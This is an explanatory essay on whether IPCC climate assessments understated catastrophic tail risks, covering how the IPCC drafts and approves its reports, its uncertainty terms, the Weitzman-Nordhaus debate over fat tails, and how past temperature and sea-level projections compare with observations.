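# Whether consensus climate assessments understated catastrophic tail risks

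## What is a consensus climate assessment, and how could it understate a risk?

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses research on climate change for governments. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the United Nations Environment Programme founded it in 1988, and it now has 195 member states. Every five to seven years, the IPCC recruits hundreds of volunteer scientists to review published research and write an assessment report, but it does no research of its own. The First Assessment Report came out in 1990 and the Sixth between 2021 and 2023, and authors are now drafting the Seventh. Each assessment has three main volumes, one from each working group. Working Group I covers the physical science, Working Group II covers impacts and adaptation, and Working Group III covers ways of cutting emissions.

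Each volume comes with a short Summary for Policymakers, and governments must agree on its wording line by line. Some critics argue that a text needing approval from so many parties will play down unlikely but disastrous outcomes. Others think the reports are accurate, or that they gave extreme scenarios too much attention. To judge between these views, readers need to know who controls which parts of the text, what the IPCC's terms for uncertainty mean, and which of at least three different complaints a critic means by "understated".

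### Who decides what

Under the IPCC's amended procedures (IPCC 2013), experts at a scoping meeting first draft a report's outline. The Panel, meaning the member governments in plenary session, then decides whether to prepare the report and agrees on its scope, schedule and budget.

The Seventh Assessment Report shows how much governments can delay at this stage. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reports that in October 2026 they failed for the sixth meeting in a row to agree on when to publish the three volumes. One group wants all three published in time for the "global stocktake" of late 2028, the Paris Agreement's formal review of collective progress. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia have been among the most vocal supporters of publishing the volumes on impacts and mitigation afterwards. Joyce Kimutai, who represents Kenya at the IPCC, argues in *Inside the deadlock at the world's top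 climate science body* (2026) that a very fast process would not be inclusive, and some scientists from less-resourced countries struggle to publish in time or to take leave for unpaid work. In December governments agreed on a budget for 2027 but postponed the timeline decision again, to a March meeting in Singapore, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). The dispute is about dates, though, and all four options listed in Bomzan's *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (2026) put the physical-science volume in April or May 2028. The deadlock is good evidence that a group of governments can stall the IPCC, but it provides no evidence on whether governments weaken its findings.

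Governments have less control over who writes. They and observer organisations nominate authors, but the bureau of each working group, a committee of elected members, makes the selection and may add experts it knows from their publications. A government therefore cannot keep a scientist out just by not nominating them. The bureau must aim for a range of scientific views, a spread of regions, a balance of men and women, and a mix of new and experienced authors.

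The lead authors then write the chapters from the literature, giving priority to peer-reviewed papers. They may use reports from governments, industry or research institutions if they check the quality, but not blogs or broadcasts. Journals must also have accepted the papers by a closing date, which was 31 January 2021 for the physical-science volume of the Sixth Assessment Report. So the lead authors have little to work with if nobody has yet published research on a danger.

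Within a chapter team, consensus means agreement, though not unanimity, among the authors on the state of the evidence. IPCC procedures require lead authors to record scientifically valid views that they cannot reconcile with the consensus. A well-supported high estimate should therefore appear in the chapter, but the authors decide how prominently. Critics who think scientists err "on the side of least drama", demanding more evidence for alarming conclusions than for mild ones, believe much of the understatement arises at this stage, before any government has seen a draft.

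Drafts go through two rounds of review. Experts comment on the first draft, normally for eight weeks. Experts and governments comment on the second, with each government sending one integrated set of comments. Two to four review editors per chapter check that the authors give every substantive comment proper consideration, but the authors remain responsible for the text and need not follow the comments. When the chapters are finished, governments "accept" them as a whole, which in IPCC usage means they judge the material comprehensive, objective and balanced without going through it line by line. The cover must carry the words "but not approved in detail".

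Governments review the Summary for Policymakers much more closely. The working group's co-chairs are responsible for the draft, governments send written comments, and delegates then "approve" the text sentence by sentence in a plenary session. Delegates should consult the chapters' coordinating lead authors to keep the summary consistent with the chapters. Once the working group has approved the summary, the full Panel cannot change it. The summary can also lead to changes in the chapters. After a chapter is accepted, its authors may make changes beyond minor editing only where needed for consistency with the summary, and they must list those changes in writing.

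On paper, one country cannot veto a sentence in an IPCC report. *Principles Governing IPCC Work* (IPCC, 2013) commits governments to "use all best endeavours to reach consensus". If they fail, the WMO's general regulations settle procedural questions, while for reports the dissenters may explain their views and have them recorded. In practice, delegates work hard to avoid that outcome, and an objection usually leads to new wording. For *Inside the IPCC*, O'Reilly, Vardy and De Pryck (2024) attended twelve lead-author meetings during the Sixth Assessment, conducted more than 200 interviews and watched the approval sessions over Zoom. They found that delegates edit the text to reach consensus, sometimes at the expense of clarity, and that this difficult process gives the summary its authority with governments. They also describe authors borrowing from diplomacy and drafting language that will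 be politically acceptable because it looks neutral. None of this shows that the edits favour milder statements, since vaguer wording can make a risk sound either smaller or larger.

The consistency rule protects against a summary that contradicts the chapters, but it does much less to prevent omissions, since a shorter text can leave out a finding and still be consistent with the longer one. Governments that wanted to weaken a warning would therefore find it easier to delete it than to reverse it.

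### What the words for uncertainty mean

IPCC authors use two separate scales. The likelihood scale attaches probabilities to words. *Summary for Policymakers* (Allan, Arias and colleagues), which summarizes the Sixth Assessment's physical-science volume, gives the scale as follows.

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
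| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | above 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The five-step confidence scale, from very low to very high, expresses how good the evidence is and how much experts agree on it. Experts can have high confidence in a very weak claim. For example, Allan and colleagues have high confidence that tipping points "cannot be ruled out", which means only that they are possible.

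Equilibrium climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, is a good example. Allan and colleagues give a best estimate of 3°C, a likely range of 2.5°C to 4°C and a very likely range of 2°C to 5°C. "Likely" means at least a 66% chance that the true value lies inside the range, so up to a third of the probability may lie outside it. The summary does not give the split between the low side and the high side. If the split is even, the chance of a sensitivity above 4°C could be as high as 17%, and the chance of one above 5°C could be as high as 5%. Both ranges extend twice as far above the best estimate as below it, and Allan and colleagues have only medium confidence in the 5°C limit, compared with high confidence in the 2°C limit.

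A reader who takes the top of a likely range as the worst case has badly misread it. The mistake is easy to make because, in ordinary speech, a "likely range" sounds like it covers everything that might happen.

The tail of a probability distribution is the part far from the expected value, and tail risk is the risk from improbable but very harmful outcomes there. Some of these outcomes involve a tipping point, a critical threshold beyond which a system reorganises, often abruptly or irreversibly. The summary's examples are forest dieback and much faster melting of the Antarctic ice sheet. For many tail outcomes, nobody can estimate the probability reliably. The IPCC uses the term "deep uncertainty" when experts do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities or even the right model of how causes lead to effects. Despite its name, the Sixth Assessment's category of "low-likelihood, high-impact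 outcomes" includes outcomes whose probability is not well known as well as those whose probability is low. When authors cannot estimate a probability, they can still offer a storyline, a physically consistent account of how an outcome could come about.

Nearly every projection also depends on an emissions scenario, an assumed future path of emissions that modellers feed into climate models. Under the Sixth Assessment's intermediate scenario, warming by 2081–2100 is very likely to be between 2.1°C and 3.5°C above the level of 1850–1900; under its very high scenario, SSP5-8.5, the range is 3.3°C to 5.7°C. Working Group I did not assess how probable any of its five scenarios was. Each range applies only if emissions follow the given path, so readers cannot derive from them an overall probability of, say, 5°C of warming. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (2024),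 a paper written mostly by people who had served as IPCC authors, traces the decision not to assign probabilities to the scenarios of 2000, whose creators resisted pressure to name a most likely path. They thought that probabilities would mislead because technology and society are so uncertain and because people change course in response to what they expect.

The same paper shows that the reports described uncertainty in different ways, so comparing them requires care. The First Assessment Report had no common scale and expressed confidence that research would reduce the uncertainties. The Second warned of "surprises" from non-linearities in the climate system. Guidance for the Third (2001) defined confidence levels as probability ranges, so "medium confidence" meant 33% to 67%, which it no longer does. Guidance for the Fourth (2007) recommended fixed probability ranges for words such as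 "likely", but the working groups still applied the guidance differently.

### Three meanings of "understated"

A critic who claims that the IPCC understated the danger of rising seas may mean that its central projection was too low, that it omitted the worst outcomes or gave them too little probability, or that it reported them but hardly anyone noticed. People often confuse these claims and then treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

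The claim that the central projection was too low is the easiest to test, because we can compare the best estimate or the middle of the range in an old projection with later measurements. The comparison has to adjust for any difference between assumed and actual emissions, since a projection can miss because emissions differed, even if the climate science was sound. Measurements that repeatedly land above the centre, for several quantities and over several reports, would confirm the claim, while measurements scattered on both sides would refute it. A single miss is weak evidence. Even a long record of accurate central projections would not show whether assessments estimated the tail correctly, since two forecasters can share a best estimate of 3°C and disagree tenfold about the chance of 6°C.

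Critics can use the published documents to show that the tail was missing or too thin. Their criticism holds if researchers had published credible estimates of worse outcomes by the closing date for literature, and the authors left them out or drew a range narrower than those estimates warranted. It does not hold if the authors considered the estimates and set them aside for reasons that were sound on the evidence then available. A later report with a higher upper limit does not prove the earlier one wrong, because new evidence can change a range that was honestly drawn.

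Critics can also check how often outcomes fall outside an assessment's stated ranges. No more than about a third should fall outside the "likely" ranges, so if half do, mostly on the high side, the ranges were too narrow. But this test works poorly for rare events. Suppose ten independent projections each state a 1% chance of a disastrous overshoot, and the true chance is 5%. The probability of seeing no overshoot in all ten is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, if the stated chance is right, and 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, if the true chance is 5%. Seeing no overshoot is the most probable result in both cases, so it is weak evidence for either. Real climate projections are also not independent, which weakens the test further. Arguments about the far tail therefore have to rest mainly on the documents and the physics.

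One complaint is that assessments stated the tail risk but gave it too little prominence. After accepting a report, the IPCC publishes its review drafts, the reviewers' comments and the authors' responses, so a researcher can trace how one outcome is described in the chapter, the draft summary and the approved summary, and then how newspapers and coastal planners treat it. The complaint would be supported if the chapter gives a number for the outcome but the summary has only a vague phrase, or if planners prepare only for the likely range. A plain statement in the summary that planners then use would be evidence against it.

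People can agree on every fact about an assessment and still disagree about whether it understated a risk, as the Sixth Assessment's treatment of sea level shows. For the very high emissions scenario, Allan and colleagues put the likely rise by 2100 at 0.63 to 1.01 metres, with medium confidence. They add that a rise approaching 2 metres "cannot be ruled out", with low confidence, because of deep uncertainty about ice sheets. The summary therefore includes the 2-metre outcome, but a critic can still object that most readers will remember 1 metre. A defender can reply that a low-confidence figure deserves less room than a medium-confidence one. How much room it deserves depends on how bad a 2-metre rise would be as well as how probable it is.

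## Why can a small chance of extreme warming outweigh the likely outcome?

Economists calculate expected damage by multiplying the damage from each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. An improbable outcome can account for most of the total if it is bad enough. Whether it does depends on how fast damage grows with warming.

A hypothetical forecast gives a 35% chance of 2°C of warming, a 45% chance of 3°C, a 17% chance of 4°C and a 3% chance of 6°C. The most likely outcome is 3°C, and the average is 2.9°C. If damage grows with the square of warming, 6°C is four times as bad as 3°C and accounts for about 12% of the expected damage. If damage grows with the sixth power, 6°C is 64 times as bad as 3°C and accounts for about 57%.

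| Warming | Probability | Share of expected damage (square) | Share of expected damage (sixth power) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 35% | 15% | 1% |
| 3°C | 45% | 44% | 13% |
| 4°C | 17% | 29% | 28% |
| 6°C | 3% | 12% | 57% |

Suppose the forecasters had understated the tail, giving 6°C a probability of 1% and moving the other two percentage points to 4°C. Expected damage would fall by 4% under the square rule and by 35% under the sixth-power rule. The same mistake can therefore be trivial or serious, depending on the damage function, the formula that converts warming into losses.

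A 3% risk is not small by everyday standards. The IPCC's term "extremely unlikely" covers probabilities of up to 5%, and Quiggin (2018) points out in *why extremely unlikely climate events matter* that most of the risks people insure against, such as car crashes or death in a given year, fall in that range.

Economists know very little about the damage function at high temperatures. Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, criticises a common formula that William Nordhaus used in his climate-economy model DICE and that is close to the square rule at low temperatures. At 10°C of warming, it gives a loss of only 19% of world output. If the economy grows by 2% a year for two centuries, that loss would leave people 44 times as rich as today instead of 55 times, which is equivalent to cutting annual growth to 1.9%. Weitzman finds this absurdly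 mild for a climate the Earth last had more than 30 million years ago, though he adds that Nordhaus never meant the formula for such temperatures. Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, uses a deliberately simple formula that gives a 91% loss at 10°C, but neither figure is based on observation.

### Thin and fat tails

The invented forecast stops at 6°C, but a real distribution may continue to 8°C, 10°C or beyond. How much these higher temperatures add to expected damage depends on whether probability falls faster than damage rises. The probability of extreme values falls exponentially or faster in a thin-tailed distribution, such as the normal bell curve, and more slowly in a fat-tailed one. The standard fat-tailed example is the Pareto distribution, in which doubling the threshold always divides the probability of exceeding it by the same factor.

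Weitzman assumed a 50% chance that climate sensitivity exceeds 3°C and a 15% chance that it exceeds 4.5°C, then fitted a normal curve and a Pareto curve to those two figures. The chance of exceeding 6°C is 2% under the normal curve and 6% under the Pareto curve. The chance of exceeding 10°C is less than one in a million under the normal curve and 1.4% under the Pareto curve. Two experts could therefore agree on the chances of exceeding 3°C and 4.5°C and still differ by a factor of 20,000 on the chance of exceeding 10°C.

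Climate feedbacks give a physical reason to expect a long upper tail. Without them, doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by about 1.2°C. Feedbacks, such as the extra water vapour in warmer air, amplify this. A simple formula for the resulting warming is 1.2 ÷ (1 − g), where g measures the feedbacks' combined strength. If g is 0.5, the warming is 2.4°C. If g is 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8, it is 3°C, 4°C or 6°C. Even if scientists are equally likely to overestimate or underestimate g, an underestimate would throw off their warming estimate by more than an overestimate of the same size.

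That makes a lopsided distribution likely, but it does not prove that the tail is fat in the strict sense. Pindyck notes that theoretical climate models can produce thin or fat tails depending on their parameters, and says he knows of no data that could show which is right.

### The dismal theorem

Weitzman began the economists' dispute with *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). He argued that fat tails are close to unavoidable and can overwhelm ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a result he called the "dismal theorem".

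The argument starts from uncertainty about how the climate will respond. Suppose the possible outcomes follow a bell curve, but researchers have to estimate its width from a limited number of observations. Extreme events are rare, so the observations contain little information about them, and the curve could be much wider than it looks. Averaging over all the possible widths turns the bell curve into a fat-tailed one, known as Student's t-distribution. More data make the tail thinner, but it stays fatter than a bell curve's tail with any finite amount of data.

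The theorem also depends on an assumption about welfare. Weitzman uses a standard formula in which utility, economists' measure of well-being, falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. In a common version, utility is −1/C, where C is consumption as a fraction of today's level. Marginal utility, the value of one extra unit of consumption, is then 1/C². An extra unit is therefore worth 10,000 times as much to people living on 1% of today's consumption as it is to people today.

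Finally, Weitzman assumes that each further degree of warming cuts consumption by the same proportion, with no limit on the total loss. Marginal utility then rises exponentially with warming, while the probability of that warming falls only as a power law. Exponential growth eventually exceeds any power-law decline, so multiplying the two and summing over all levels of warming gives an infinite total. Taken literally, this result implies that a society should give up almost everything it has to reduce the risk.

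Weitzman did not recommend that. To make the sum finite, he set a minimum level of consumption and tied it to the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from what people will pay for a slightly lower risk of death. If that value is 100 times annual consumption per person, the minimum is about 1% of today's consumption. The appropriate value for the survival of civilisation might be far higher, and a multiple of 1,000 lowers the minimum to 0.1%. The exact theorem is that expected marginal utility grows without limit as this value grows.

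His temperature estimates are much shakier than his mathematics. He averaged the upper limits from 22 studies cited in the Fourth Assessment Report, which gave roughly a 5% chance of a climate sensitivity above 7°C. He then added warming from carbon that heated soils might release, and estimated a 5% chance of more than 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C, over about two centuries. He himself called these figures crude guesses.

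### The critics and Weitzman's replies

Nordhaus argued in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, and he developed the case in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010). He mainly criticized Weitzman's welfare formula. Under that formula, people should pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid that might destroy all consumption, even if the chance of impact is 1 in 10 to the power of a million. But societies accept tiny risks of ruin when prevention costs too much.

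Weitzman answered in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009) that Nordhaus uses the same family of welfare formulas in his models. If the formula gives unreasonable results at very low consumption, Nordhaus's results also depend on a choice that nobody can justify well.

Pindyck kept the formula but stopped marginal utility from rising beyond a chosen temperature. He compared a thin-tailed and a fat-tailed distribution that both give about a 10% chance of warming above 4.5°C. Without a cap, expected marginal utility is 13 for the thin tail and infinite for the fat one. With a cap at 15°C, his formulas give about 13 and 17. At 10°C the two are almost equal, at 12.6 and 12.8, and at 6°C the thin tail gives the higher figure, 11.2 against 9.0. The order reverses because the thin-tailed distribution puts more probability on moderate warming, with a 36% chance of at least 2°C compared with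 23% for the fat-tailed one. A fat tail is therefore not always a reason to spend more on cutting emissions.

Pindyck's calculation shows that any cap makes the infinite answer finite, but it also supports the reply Weitzman had already given, that the answer then depends on where the analyst sets the cap. Raising the cap from 6°C to 15°C nearly doubles the fat-tailed result, and no data show which cap is right.

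Nordhaus also tried to limit the tail with evidence. Ice from Vostok in Antarctica shows that temperature and carbon dioxide rose and fell together over the past 400,000 years. Since warming also releases carbon dioxide, the slope of that relationship should overstate climate sensitivity, so Nordhaus used it to argue that sensitivity is at most about 12°C. A limit that high does little to reassure anyone who thinks 8°C might be ruinous. Weitzman had allowed for such a bound in his original paper, and argued that the possible loss of welfare would still be almost unlimited.

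Nordhaus looked for direct evidence on economic collapse in ten-year falls in output per person across 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. The tail was not fat enough to produce an infinite result unless people were much more averse to risk than economists usually assume. It was fatter among falls of more than 70%, and the most extreme observations all came from Liberia. A serious weakness of the comparison is that when one country's economy collapses, others can still trade with it and send aid, which might not happen in a global disaster.

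Nordhaus's point about policy is harder to dismiss, because the theorem contains no policy choice and a tail matters to a decision only if the decision can change it. If nobody could deflect the worst asteroids, they would be irrelevant to how much to spend on deflection. Weitzman calculated that people can change the climate tail substantially. Under his Pareto curve, holding greenhouse gases at the equivalent of 500 parts per million of carbon dioxide instead of 700 cuts the chance of warming by more than 10°C from 3.2% to 0.8%. He compares limiting greenhouse gases in this way to buying insurance.

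By 2011 Weitzman and Nordhaus agreed on more than the theorem's name suggests. Weitzman accepted that a fat-tailed temperature distribution has little practical effect unless damage also rises steeply with temperature. In *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), Nordhaus agreed that tail events need careful analysis, but found no universal rule for when cost-benefit analysis applies. The theorem shows why giving the tail too little probability could be expensive, but it cannot show that the IPCC did so. It also shows that the cost of such an error depends on damage estimates that climate scientists cannot supply.

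### How estimates of climate sensitivity narrowed

In 1979 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences, chaired by the meteorologist Jule Charney, estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet by 1.5°C to 4.5°C. The IPCC's first three assessments kept that range. The Fourth, in 2007, raised the lower end of its likely range to 2°C, and the Fifth, in 2013, put it back to 1.5°C. The upper end stayed at 4.5°C until the Sixth, in 2021, which gave a likely range of 2.5°C to 4°C and a very likely range of 2°C to 5°C.

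The change came mainly from combining different kinds of evidence, which Nordhaus and Weitzman had already disagreed about how to do. Nordhaus objected that averaging the upper limits of 22 studies exaggerates the tail, because independent studies together provide more information than any one of them. He imagined two samples, one of ten observations and one of 10,000. Averaging their margins of error gives about 0.36, while pooling the data gives a margin of about 0.02. Weitzman conceded that the best way to combine the studies was unclear, but saw them as rival models rather than repeated measurements of the same thing. He said he would still find the chance of a climate sensitivity above 6.4°C disturbing even if Nordhaus's method cut it from 5% to 2%.

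Sherwood, Webb and colleagues (2020), in *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence*, estimated climate sensitivity from three kinds of evidence: the physics of feedbacks, especially clouds; the warming since the nineteenth century; and the climates of the distant past. The Sixth Assessment drew on their work. A very high sensitivity has to fit all three kinds of evidence, but it would imply, for instance, that the low carbon dioxide of the last ice age made the planet colder than the geological evidence indicates.

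Suppose each of the three kinds of evidence is half as probable at a sensitivity of 5°C as at 3°C. One kind alone only weakly favours 3°C, but if the three are independent, together they are one-eighth as probable at 5°C (½ × ½ × ½). The calculation fails if the same mistake affects more than one kind, so Sherwood and colleagues also tested less favourable assumptions. Their main estimate gave a 66% range of 2.6°C to 3.9°C, and in the tests the range stayed within 2.3°C to 4.5°C.

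The top of the likely range for climate sensitivity came down as the evidence improved. It should have gone up if earlier assessments had set it too low, so the drop counts against the claim that they understated climate sensitivity. But the drop is only weak evidence about values of 6°C or more, which lie outside all of these ranges.

Some scientists reject the new range. The climatologist James Hansen and colleagues argued for a sensitivity of about 4.5°C in *Global Warming Has Accelerated* (2025). They think that particles of air pollution, which reflect sunlight, have offset more greenhouse warming than the IPCC assumed. If so, a smaller net push produced the warming we have measured, and the climate must be more sensitive. *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions on the U.S. Climate*, written the same year by five authors commissioned by the US Department of Energy,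 argued that climate models are too sensitive and exaggerate future warming. The pollution argument depends on how much the particles cool the climate, which is hard to measure. A high or low estimate of sensitivity from one kind of evidence also has to fit the other kinds.

### The 18% figure

*Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) attributes to the IPCC an 18% probability that climate sensitivity exceeds 4.5°C. This much-repeated figure is higher than the Sixth Assessment's ranges suggest. The University of Cambridge's press page for the paper gives it as "roughly 18%".

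If the probability outside the Sixth Assessment's ranges is split evenly between high and low values, the chance of exceeding 4°C is at most 17% and the chance of exceeding 5°C is at most 5%. A smooth curve between those two points puts the chance of exceeding 4.5°C at about 9%, half the quoted figure.

The ranges do not strictly rule out 18%, because the IPCC did not say that the probability outside the likely range is split evenly between the high and low ends. But if probability declines steadily above 4°C, reaching 18% requires at least 26% of the total probability to lie above 4°C. At most 34% lies outside the likely range, so no more than 8% could then lie below 2.5°C. Nothing in the published ranges supports such an uneven split.

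Kemp and colleagues cite the whole physical-science volume without a chapter or page, so readers can't tell from the citation who calculated the number. Two older figures are close to it. Weitzman read the Fourth Assessment's likely range of 2°C to 4.5°C as allowing up to a 17% chance of a sensitivity above 4.5°C. The widest range in Sherwood and colleagues' tests also ends at 4.5°C, which would leave about a 17% chance of a higher value if the tails are equal. Kemp and colleagues cite the Sherwood paper in the same passage, so they may have attributed its most pessimistic result to the IPCC, but this is a guess.

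## Have past IPCC projections erred on the low side?

In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues examined whether climate scientists had exaggerated the dangers of warming, as sceptics often claimed. They reviewed studies that compared earlier projections, mostly the IPCC's, with what had happened since. They found little exaggeration and a good deal of understatement, and concluded that scientists lean toward milder predictions, which they explained as "erring on the side of least drama". Later measurements support their finding of understatement for sea level and polar ice, but not for warming.

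### The four studies

Rahmstorf, Cazenave and colleagues (2007), in *Recent Climate Observations Compared to Projections*, compared observations with the projections in the IPCC's Third Assessment Report of 2001, which start in 1990. Satellites showed the sea rising by 3.3 ± 0.4 mm a year between 1993 and 2006, while the IPCC's best estimate was less than 2 mm. The measurements were at the very top of the IPCC's widest range, which allowed for uncertainty about ice on land. Temperature had risen by 0.33°C in 16 years, in the upper part of the projected range. Carbon dioxide had followed the projection almost exactly, partly by luck, because errors in assumed emissions and in the carbon absorbed by land and sea cancelled out. Rahmstorf and colleagues warned that the period was short and that natural variation could explain much of the gap in sea level.

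Roger Pielke Jr., who studies science policy, reviewed IPCC projections going back to the First Assessment Report of 1990 in a letter to *Nature Geoscience*. The letter's main finding, quoted in *Real Climate on My Letter to Nature Geosciences* (Pielke, 2008), was that temperatures were at the low end of the range projected in 1990 and the high end of the range projected in 2001, while the 1990 best estimate for sea level was too high and the 2001 estimate too low. Pielke concluded that newer projections were not obviously better than older ones. Brysse and colleagues concede that the 1990 report overpredicted both temperature and sea level, but they say the three later assessments show either no bias or underestimation.

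In the third study, a committee of the US National Research Council judged in 2009 that IPCC projections "may have been too conservative" on emissions, surface temperature and sea level. Brysse and colleagues quote this judgement but give no measurements to support it, so it adds little to the other three studies.

In 2009, 26 scientists wrote the *Copenhagen Diagnosis* to update governments on research since the IPCC's Fourth Assessment Report in 2007. It reported that warming over 25 years had matched projections, at 0.19°C per decade, but that sea level had risen by 3.4 mm a year over 15 years, about 80% faster than the IPCC had projected. The area of Arctic summer sea ice that melted in 2007–2009 was about 40% greater than the Fourth Assessment Report's average projection, according to Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *Climate Change Accelerating Beyond Expectations, Say Leading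 Scientists*.

Brysse and colleagues also looked at hurricanes, on which the IPCC's 2007 statements were slightly more forceful than those of a ten-member expert group three years later. They conclude that the IPCC did not exaggerate, because the difference is small. This is not a case of understatement either.

### Warming

Rahmstorf and colleagues found a warming trend of 0.22°C per decade for 1990–2006, above the 0.15°C to 0.20°C projected in 2001. The Potsdam Institute's *Updated graphs of Rahmstorf et al. (Science 2007)* extended the data to 2010 and reported a trend of between 0.17°C and 0.19°C, near the centre of the projections. Some cooler years had lowered the trend, which fitted Rahmstorf's original suspicion that natural variation was the main reason for the fast warming.

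Two years later the same projection looked too high. In *global temperature trends and ipcc*, Pielke (2013) calculated that warming between 1990 and 2012 was 80% of the rate projected in 2001, 91% of that projected in 1995 and 47% of that projected in 1990. He used the warmest of four temperature records, so the others would have given lower figures. Between 2007 and 2013, a critic could therefore have cited the 2001 projection as evidence of understatement, accuracy or exaggeration, depending on the year.

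Pielke compared the measurements with a single line for each report. Stefan Rahmstorf objected to this in *Model-data-comparison, Lesson 2* (2008), because the IPCC always gave ranges, and a measurement can miss the line but still fall inside the range. He also pointed out that the 1990 scenario included greenhouse gases but left out aerosols, air pollution particles that cool the climate. This gave the scenario stronger heating than the real world, so comparing it with real temperatures could not show whether the climate science was wrong.

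Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), found a way to separate the two kinds of error. Climate scientists call a change in the planet's energy balance a forcing and measure it in watts per square metre. Hausfather and colleagues divided the warming in each projection by the forcing it assumed, did the same for the real world, and compared the results. They multiplied each ratio by 3.7, the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide, to express it in degrees:

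implied warming = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing)

A model with a correct climate response and wrong emissions will fail a plain comparison of temperatures but pass this one.

In its 1990 report, the IPCC projected warming of about 0.3°C per decade if emissions continued as usual, with a range of 0.2°C to 0.5°C. The forcing in that projection rose 55% faster than the best estimate of the real forcing. Dividing 0.3°C by 1.55 gives 0.19°C per decade, close to the 0.17°C to 0.19°C measured between 1990 and 2010. This rough check suggests that most of the overprediction came from the assumed forcing.

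Hausfather and colleagues tested 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001. On temperature alone, ten were consistent with measurements up to 2017, four were too warm and three were too cool. After correcting for differences between projected and actual forcing, 14 were consistent. The projections from the first three IPCC reports passed both tests. The main analysis excluded the 2007 report because ten years of data were too few. Hausfather and colleagues found no evidence that the models had systematically overestimated or underestimated warming.

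Their test is fairly easy to pass, though, because a projection counts as consistent if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between it and the measurements includes zero, and that interval is wide over short periods. They also gave each projection a skill score, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than assuming no warming. The score for the 2001 report could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.98, so the test could have missed a moderate bias in either direction.

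The correction also depends on knowing the real forcing. If James Hansen and colleagues are right that aerosols have cooled the planet more than the IPCC assumed, the real forcing was smaller and the old projections would look too low. Hausfather and colleagues allowed for this uncertainty by using 1,000 estimates of past forcing, but that helps only if their range includes the true value.

Their data also stop before the record heat of 2023 and 2024, but two hot years change a long trend only slightly. If natural variation added 0.2°C to each of the last two years, it would raise a trend fitted to 1990–2006 by about 0.07°C per decade, but a trend fitted to 1990–2024 by only about 0.02°C per decade. The recent heat would have to persist for years before it could undermine the IPCC's good record on warming. It may still be an early sign that Hansen is right about aerosols, but a few years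 of data cannot show whether aerosols or natural variation caused it.

### Sea level and sea ice

IPCC projections of sea level stayed too low for longer than those of temperature. Rahmstorf, Foster and Cazenave (2012), in *Comparing climate projections to observations up to 2011*, found that warming agreed well with the IPCC's best estimates, but that sea level was still rising faster than projected. Their figures for 1993–2011, quoted in Skeptical Science's *Rahmstorf et al. Validate IPCC Temperature Projections, Find Sea Level Rise Underestimated*, were 3.2 mm a year measured and 2.0 mm a year projected. Climate models also underestimated the rise between 1961 and 2003 by about half. Underestimates in two different periods are better evidence of a real bias than an underestimate in one, since natural variation should sometimes have pushed the other way.

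A 2025 evaluation found a much smaller error in an older report. Torbjörn Törnqvist and colleagues compared the IPCC's 1996 Second Assessment Report with 30 years of satellite data. The IPCC had projected a rise of almost 8 cm, and the sea rose by 9 cm, according to Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*. But the projection had underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by more than 2 cm. Since the total was only about 1 cm too low, the other parts of the projection must together have been about 1 cm too high. The close match was therefore partly luck, and it hid an underestimate of ice-sheet melt, the part of the system that could do the most damage later.

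A rise of almost 8 cm in 30 years is about 2.6 mm a year, compared with about 2 mm a year in the 2001 report. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because they cover different periods and the rise is accelerating. Still, the IPCC's best estimate seems to have become less accurate between 1996 and 2001. Over three reports, the sea-level projections went from too high to slightly low to much too low. Institutional caution would not obviously produce that sequence unless the caution grew over time.

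The causes of the 2001 miss are also less clear than Brysse and colleagues suggest. They trace it partly to ice loss from Greenland and Antarctica. But Rahmstorf and colleagues wrote in 2007 that the ice sheets had contributed little up to then, and that most of the rapid rise came from the expansion of warming seawater and from glaciers outside the polar regions. Ice-sheet losses were growing quickly, though, and the 2007 IPCC report left out future changes in the speed of ice flow, which set off a separate dispute.

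Newer projections have held up better so far. Camargo, in *A comparison between regional sea-level projections and observations*, filtered short-term variation out of satellite measurements and compared the rest with projections region by region. The two agreed, within a 90% confidence interval, over 96% of the ocean's area. If anything, projections of the rise from added water, rather than from expansion, tended to be too high. Neighbouring parts of the ocean rise and fall together, so the comparison provides far fewer independent tests than the area suggests, but it shows no sign that recent projections are too low.

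Arctic sea ice is the clearest case of a projection that was too mild. The *Copenhagen Diagnosis* reported that the ice had retreated faster than in any of the models assessed in the 2007 report. The comparison covers only three summers and starts with 2007, when the ice reached a record low, so one unusual year makes the gap look larger. But summer ice stayed near or below its declining trend afterwards and set another record low in 2012, so the gap was not due to 2007 alone.

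Other scientists have described the same split between warming and ice. Science Feedback's *New York Times op-ed claiming scientists underestimated climate change lacks supporting evidence* collects several scientists' reviews of a 2019 op-ed that accused climate scientists of getting climate change badly wrong. Alexis Berg of Harvard University wrote that warming had gone essentially as projected, while sea ice and the ice sheets had melted faster than early predictions. He put the difference down to how little scientists knew about polar ice at the time, which made their predictions very cautious.

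| Variable | Assessment report | Projection | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
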